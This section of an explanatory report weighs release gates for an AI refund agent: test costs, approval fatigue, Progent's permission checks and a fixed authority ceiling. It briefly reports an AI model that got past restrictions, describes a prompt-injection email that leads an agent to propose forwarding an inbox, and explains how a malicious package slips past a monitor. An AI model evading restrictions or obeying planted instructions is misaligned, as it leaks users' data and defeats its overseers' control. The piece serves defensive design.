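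## Deciding which releases to stop, and at what cost

A release gate is a check that a version has to pass before it goes to users. The refund shop could put many comparisons in its gate, with costs ranging from a fraction of a cent to thousands of dollars. Most also produce questions for a person, who will probably read the first few more carefully than the fiftieth.

### What each check costs

Comparing hashes, tool definitions and permissions takes almost no computing time. Ameur and colleagues timed SchemaCaps on a two-core machine, where the median decision on a changed tool took 22 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.5 seconds. The client makes that decision once per change. A solver also needs little computing time to compare versions of a function as short as the refund check, but a developer has to set up the comparison.

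Behavioural tests cost more because every run uses a model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The average token cost per attempt ranged from $0.014 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol passed almost as many attempts as GPT-6 Astra (61.4% against 62.5%) at $0.19 per attempt. The cost also depended on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in one scaffold and $1.94 in another. These estimates exclude grading and infrastructure.

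The price of running an agent varies with the task. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents search scanned financial records, an attempt cost $0.62 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.56 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.45 with Gemini 4 Argon. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test with about 1,000 runs per agent, cost $50 to $500 per agent, or roughly $0.05 to $0.50 a run.

The table applies two of the ShellBench prices to tests of the refund agent:

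| Test | Runs | At $0.19 a run | At $1.10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 matched cases on both versions | 800 | $152 | $880 |
| 3,100 matched cases, for a margin of half a percentage point | 6,200 | $1,178 | $6,820 |
| Clean runs of the new version, to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5,700 | $33,000 |

The shop also has to write the cases. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), language models wrote customer-support tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Writing the set cost $725, or roughly $2.50 per task, and running the agents on it cost $520. At $2.50 each, 400 cases would cost the shop about $1,000, which is more than it would pay to run them once on both versions, but it can reuse them for later releases.

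Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a public comparison called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, and running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers have shortened some tests of single answers by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best saving for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

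That saving comes from keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This shortcut is unsuitable for detecting widened abilities because it discards the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, where a new ability would show up first.

Somebody also has to read the runs that an automatic grader flags. When human annotators checked a sample of safety decisions by ShellBench's grader, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

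### How often each rule interrupts someone

For tool changes, the main expense is the number of questions that reach a person. In their pilot, Ameur and colleagues counted how many re-approvals four rules would have required:

| Rule | When it requires re-approval | Re-approvals | Compatible widenings let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | After any change | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the arguments | After any change to the arguments | 1,197 | 0 |
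| SchemaCaps | After a possible widening | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility | After a change that could break old calls | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps requires only 28 more re-approvals than the compatibility rule, but for different changes. The compatibility rule interrupts people about updates that might break something and lets through 412 widenings. Like SchemaCaps, pinning whole definitions stops every widening, but 807 of the 2,004 re-approvals it requires concern only a new title or description.

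An even simpler rule would require re-approval whenever the new version accepts a call that the old one rejected. It would have produced 693 questions and still let through 22 changes that SchemaCaps stops. It can miss a changed default because it ignores what happens when a call omits an argument.

The totals exclude 907 new tools, which need approval under all four rules. With those included, SchemaCaps produces 1,552 questions, more than half of them about new tools. An organization that wants fewer interruptions could start by leaving each new tool switched off until someone needs it.

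If each question took two minutes, the 645 would take about 21 hours and the 2,004 about 67, spread over 21 months and 39 servers. Few companies would find that expensive. The greater risk is that people stop reading the questions, and Ameur and colleagues warn that 645 "still invite rubber-stamping". They did not test whether real users would find the questions useful.

### What an approval is worth

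Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read approval prompts. An outside research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

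The testers worked in a specially built environment, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is the more useful result for a release team, because it suggests that each extra question makes the others less effective.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was using the article to announce that Claude Code will stop asking most users to approve individual actions and will use "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action. Anthropic reports that this mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't work, but he points out that 11%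 of the commands would still have got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

Putting a person behind the classifier would have added little. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers stopped 6.

People re-approve releases less often than they approve commands, and each decision lasts longer. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Still, the difference suggests that people will think about a question if it is large and rare enough.

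The shop should therefore ask its reviewer one question per release, worded in terms of effects. "Version 2 can send customers' messages to any address" is easier to judge than a list of changed fields. The shop can also occasionally plant a change known to widen what the system can do in a practice release, to test whether its reviewers notice.

### The browser rule

*Extension Permissions*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, explains that Chrome disables an extension if an update requires more access than the user has granted. The extension stays off unless the user accepts the new permissions and turns it back on. Someone at a command prompt, by contrast, has unfinished work and therefore a reason to answer "yes".

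Vipul (2017) asked in *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* whether this behavior was normal. Devlin Cronin replied that it was and that the rule exists for security and privacy.

Chrome asks users fewer questions by comparing permissions' warnings. Some permissions, such as storing data, carry no warning because Chrome's developers consider them relatively harmless. Others are already covered by another permission's warning. For instance, an extension that can read browsing history can also get a list of the most visited sites without a new question.

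Chrome compares a new version's permissions with every permission the user has ever granted and not revoked. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, people who installed version 1 see no warning. This rule would be risky for an AI agent. Suppose the shop had once let an early refund agent read payment records, then removed that access. A later release could give a much more capable model access to those records without anyone's approval.

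Developers bear much of the burden of the browser rule. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed to open two pop-up windows. The only suitable permission also covered the camera, microphone and location. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 on a normal day, although Maddock thinks many of them had already stopped using it. Maddock then made the permission optional, so the extension asks for it only when needed. The loss also gave Maddock a strong reason to request less access, which is a benefit of the rule.

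### Three policies for releases

A team can gate every release, gate only the widenings it detects, or release in stages and watch what happens.

Holding every release for full review gives someone a chance to notice changes that a detector could miss. The fake Postmark package changed no tool definition, and an early version of SchemaCaps missed some changes that added authority. This policy suits a system that changes a few times a year and could do great harm, such as an agent that moves money for a bank. For a system with dozens of connectors that change every few weeks, it would delay every release, including security fixes, and reviewers would soon be approving changes by habit.

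A team can hold a release for review only when it detects that the release widens what the system can do. This saves people's attention for the changes that matter and lets ordinary fixes go out at once. The policy works well where a program can reliably compare the old and new versions, as it can for many tool arguments, permissions and short pieces of code. It works badly for a new model, because nobody can compute the full difference between two models. A team using this policy should treat every change of model as a possible widening.

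In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users, monitors it, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If something does, the team rolls back to the old version. Live use can reveal behaviour that tests missed, as OpenAI found when its long-running model got past restrictions. A staged release also limits the damage, because the other users still have the old version.

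Changing an approval default can widen what a system can do as much as adding a new tool can. Anthropic changed its approval default openly and in stages. It announced the change a week ahead, applied it to new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, and left it optional for large companies at first. People who had set their own default kept it.

Rare effects take longer to appear when a release stage is small. If the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a day and version 2 gets 1% of them, version 2 will take 300 days to handle 30,000 cases. It would take three days if the shop gave version 2 to everyone, but that would expose a hundred times as many customers each day.

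### When rollback fails

Rollback restores the system but doesn't undo what the system has done. If version 2 emails a customer's payment records to a stranger, the records stay in the stranger's inbox after the shop returns to version 1. The shop might recover a mistaken refund from an honest customer, but probably not from a fraudster.

Anthropic used a scale of this kind when it graded harm in real coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 because the user could fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The shop could sort the refund agent's effects the same way. It could test changes in reply tone on live customers, but it should gate any change that lets the agent send data or money to someone new.

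Rollback can also be slow or incomplete. Maddock had to wait 12 hours for Google to approve the corrected extension and lost more users in the meantime. An agent may have saved notes that the old version will load, so the shop has to restore the old memory as well as the old code. It also has to check that the old model is still available from its maker.

### Automatic narrowing in Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the second policy to permissions that change while an agent works. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically when

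A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver checks this condition. If the new policy allows any call that the old policy didn't, Progent treats the change as an expansion and requires approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent finds that it has to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so it needs an expansion of its permissions. When it learns Alice's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the rule so that the agent can write only to her. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the language model to propose a rule permitting the forwarding, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

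On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests with hidden instructions, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Without Progent, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases. The first policy, without later updates, reduced this to 2.5%. With updates and automatic approval of every expansion, attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

Most of the protection therefore came from starting with a narrow policy. The reviewer added the last percentage point, in a security experiment where a reviewer is likely to be alert. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can still approve an expansion by mistake. The 6% comes from changes within single tasks, so it doesn't predict how many software releases would need approval.

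The shop could use the same rule between releases. A new policy that only removes access could go out as soon as a check shows that the agent still does its job. Progent compares each policy with the current one, so restoring that access later would count as an expansion, which it would not in Chrome.

### A fixed ceiling

Approving one expansion at a time can still take a system a long way from what anyone first intended. Zhang and Zhang propose fixing a limit at the start. When a user authorises an agent, the grant sets three things:

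- a ceiling, B, which contains every effect the agent may ever have under this grant
- the authority that is active at first, P₀, which lies within B
- a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives, which the paper calls a transition envelope

The agent's active authority can shrink freely. It can grow if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, such as passing a test, but a monitor outside the agent always applies

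Pₜ = proposed authority ∩ B

so nothing outside the ceiling becomes active. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. A record of good work can't, because the agent may have produced that record itself.

The list of permitted changes answers another question, which is whether this is still the agent that the user approved. If a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent can do nothing new. For example, the shop might allow new snapshots from its current model maker but not a switch to another maker. The paper describes six kinds of change to watch for:

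| Kind of change | Example for the refund agent | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model or a revised prompt | Measure the agent again, and continue only if the change is on the list |
| Capability | A new tool, folder or account | Recalculate what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or ask for a limited new grant |
| Delegation | Another agent takes over some refunds | Give it less authority, tied to its part of the task |
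| Task phase | The agent moves from drafting replies to sending them | Require an explicit step before the agent gets the authority to send |
| Trust context | The agent saves a customer's email as a rule | Track where the rule came from, and review it before serious effects |
| Enforcement | A release loosens the sign-off rule | Block the agent, and allow only someone outside it to make the change |

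Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect will lie within a ceiling that some user set. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than the monitor believes it has requested.
3. The active authority of the agent, and of anything it delegates to, lies within a ceiling set by a user.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

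For an action a in state S, the argument is then a chain of subsets:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

Eff is what the action actually does, and Req is what the monitor interprets it as requesting. The first step follows from the second assumption. The second step holds because the monitor refuses any request outside the active authority, and the last step follows from the third assumption.

The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. The second is hard to satisfy, and the fake Postmark package violated it. A monitor would have shown a request to email one person, while the package also sent a copy to somebody else. To restore the guarantee, an operator would have to check the actual outgoing messages at a point the package couldn't bypass.

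The theorem also doesn't show that the agent is doing what the user wanted, or that it can't combine permitted effects to leak information. Zhang and Zhang report no experiment, but they suggest measuring how often grants survive a change, how often changed agents act outside their original limits, how often harmless changes suspend an agent, and how often users have to approve it again. They also leave open how to choose the ceiling, which offers little protection if it is too high and keeps interrupting useful work if it is too low.

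Even so, a ceiling is practical for a small system like the refund agent. Its owners can list the few people it should ever write to and the most it should ever pay. Reviewers could also compare every release with the same ceiling, so that ten small releases couldn't add up to a large widening without a new decision.

### When a costly test pays

A ceiling doesn't settle how much to spend on testing behaviour that stays inside it. A simple rule is to run a test if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

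p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the chance that the release has the problem, d is the chance that the test catches it, and L is the loss if the release goes out. C is the price of the test, f is the chance that a harmless release fails it, and D is the cost of the resulting delay.

The figures in this example are illustrative, apart from the run prices. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of paying 250 extra late refunds a day, averaging $30 each, and the shop would take ten days to notice. L is then $75,000. The test with 3,100 matched cases would catch the problem 95% of the time, so it would prevent an expected loss of about $3,560. It would also fail one harmless release in five, and each delay would cost $2,000, which adds an average of $380 per release to the price of the test.

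The test is worth running at $0.19 a run, when it costs about $1,560 in total, but not at $1.10 a run, when it costs $7,200. If the shop first gave the new model to only a tenth of its customers, the possible loss would fall to $7,500 and the expected saving to about $360. The test then wouldn't be worth running at either price, and a staged release would be the better way to look for this problem.

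The result is different for a leak of payment records, where the expected saving would exceed the test's cost at both prices. Suppose the leak would cost $1 million and happen in 1 run in 10,000. The new version's 3,100 runs would have only a 27% chance of revealing it, but with p still at 5%, the expected saving would be about $13,000. A staged release would help less here, because a single leak could do most of the damage. Removing the agent's access to the records would cost much less than the test and remove the risk.

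The shop should include its customers' losses in L. If it counts only its own, the calculation will favour releasing a version whose harm falls mostly on other people.

### The order of checks

The shop should run the cheap checks first and fix what they find before paying for any behavioural tests, since a later edit could mean running those tests again.

1. Compare the hashes of every part with the baseline, and read the code of any changed package that handles email or money.
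2. Compare the old and new tool arguments and permissions, and check both against the ceiling.
3. Combine the new permissions with the existing ones, and list any new routes for data to leave.
4. Use a solver to compare the limits in the scaffold's code.
5. Remove or restrict anything the shop won't accept.
6. Search for unexpected differences between the two models' answers, and turn the serious ones into test cases.
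7. Run the 400 matched cases on the corrected version, and record every effect as well as whether the agent did its job. In ShellBench, 11% of the attempts that met every requirement for correctness still failed a safety requirement.
8. Run a larger test if the expected loss justifies it.
9. Release in stages, with a plan for rollback.

### The decision on version 2

Version 2 of the refund agent fails at steps 2, 3 and 4, so the shop should not release it in its present form. It can release a corrected version with these changes:

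| Change in version 2 | Decision |
|---|---|
| "cc" argument | Accept it only for addresses at the shop's own domain |
| Access to all of crm/ | Refuse it, and offer a tool that answers only "paid" or "not paid" |
| Refund check on each item | Refuse it, and keep the €50 limit on the whole order |
| New model snapshot | Hold it until the shop adds a date check and repeats the tests |

The restricted "cc" argument lets the agent copy in a colleague. To enforce the restriction, the shop should put a small program in front of its mail server to check every recipient against the ticket and the shop's domain. The shop should also prevent the reply tool from contacting any other mail server. An instruction in the prompt would not be enough, because the model might not follow it.

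Refusing access to crm/ removes the most dangerous combination in version 2, sending payment records to strangers. The replacement tool still slightly widens what the system can do, because version 1 couldn't check whether a customer had paid. It should therefore require a person's approval.

The new refund check has no such safe version, because it doesn't limit the total the agent can pay without sign-off. If the shop wants to approve fewer refunds by hand, it can instead raise the limit on the total, so that somebody chooses the new maximum.

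The new model exceeded the shop's margin for late refunds. The shop could reject the new snapshot, but the old one will eventually be retired. It would be better for the scaffold to check the delivery date and send every late request to a person. This check only narrows what the agent can do, and it works no matter how persuasive the customer is.

The shop should then repeat the 400 cases on the corrected version. If the agent passes, the new model can start with 5% of tickets while a person approves every refund. The shop should keep the old snapshot available until the new one has handled enough tickets for the shop to trust it with refunds of €50 or less.
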